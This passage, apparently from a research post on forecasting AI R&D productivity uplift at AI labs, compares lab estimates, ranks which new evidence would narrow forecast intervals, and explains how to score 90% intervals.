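Estimates of excess uplift thus range from about 0.3 at OpenAI to 2.8 at Anthropic. Part of this gap may be real, since labs differ in their models and how they use them, but a ninefold difference is hard to believe. A forecaster who doesn't know which lab's evidence is more reliable might assume a median of 1.0 with an interval from 0.25 to 4. With the same growth as before, the successor has a median uplift of 3.0x and an interval from about 1.5x to 10x. The incremental uplift is still far less uncertain, ranging only from 1.2x to 1.8x if excess uplift doubles.

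### Which new data would help most

The best new data depend on which question the forecaster wants to answer. The table uses the spring forecast again, on the assumption that the new data confirm its medians.

| New data | Successor's total uplift | Incremental uplift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.3x–4.7x | 1.05x–1.95x |
| Present excess uplift measured to within a factor of 1.5 | 1.5x–2.9x | 1.07x–1.80x |
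| Half as much uncertainty about growth | 1.3x–4.5x | 1.11x–1.73x |

The most valuable evidence for total uplift would be a trial inside a lab in which staff do some fixed tasks without AI. The trial wouldn't have to be enormous. METR's first trial had only 246 tasks, and a result of 1.5x with the same precision would have an interval of about 1.28x to 1.75x. That is nearly the precision in the table, though the tasks would have to represent all of the staff's work, not just coding.

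The next priority would be to repeat METR's fixed-task comparison with lab staff at each release, and this would be the first priority for anyone interested only in incremental uplift. Because one comparison shows only what one model added, it would take several to show how much the gain varies between generations, which the growth interval has to capture.

An easier option is to ask the same researchers OpenAI's two trade questions before and after each release. The answers are still opinions, but researchers have given up compute and colleagues before, while few have worked at four times their normal speed.

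Records of individual tasks can rule out high estimates. METR used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its own technical staff to look for an upper bound on their productivity gains. Epoch AI had AI judges estimate how long the merged work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken without AI. The estimate exceeded 24 hours on 8% of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats such figures only as an upper bound on the time saved, because people without AI would have built less or built it differently. If such evidence showed that present uplift was below 2x, the upper end of the interval for present excess would fall from 1.7 to 0.9, while the lower end would barely change.

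Another benchmark score would help least, because it could improve only the estimate of growth. The forecaster would still have to guess how gains in benchmark scores relate to work saved.

### Scoring the interval

A forecaster can't learn much about their calibration from one successor model, and even ten leave a lot of uncertainty. If their 90% intervals really contain the outcome 90% of the time, all ten outcomes will fall inside them only 35% of the time. If the intervals contain the outcome only 70% of the time, there is still a 15% chance that at least nine of the ten will fall inside. Ten model generations take years, so it makes sense to practice on related questions that resolve sooner, such as how much staff will use an agent next month.

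A score should reward narrow intervals but penalize misses. For a 90% interval, a standard rule adds the interval's width to 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. On a logarithmic scale, the interval from 1.27x to 4.7x has a width of 1.3, and the one from 1.20x to 6.1x has a width of 1.6. If the uplift turns out to be 2x, the narrower interval's score is lower by 0.3. If it turns out to be 6x, the narrower interval scores 6.2 and the wider one scores 1.6.
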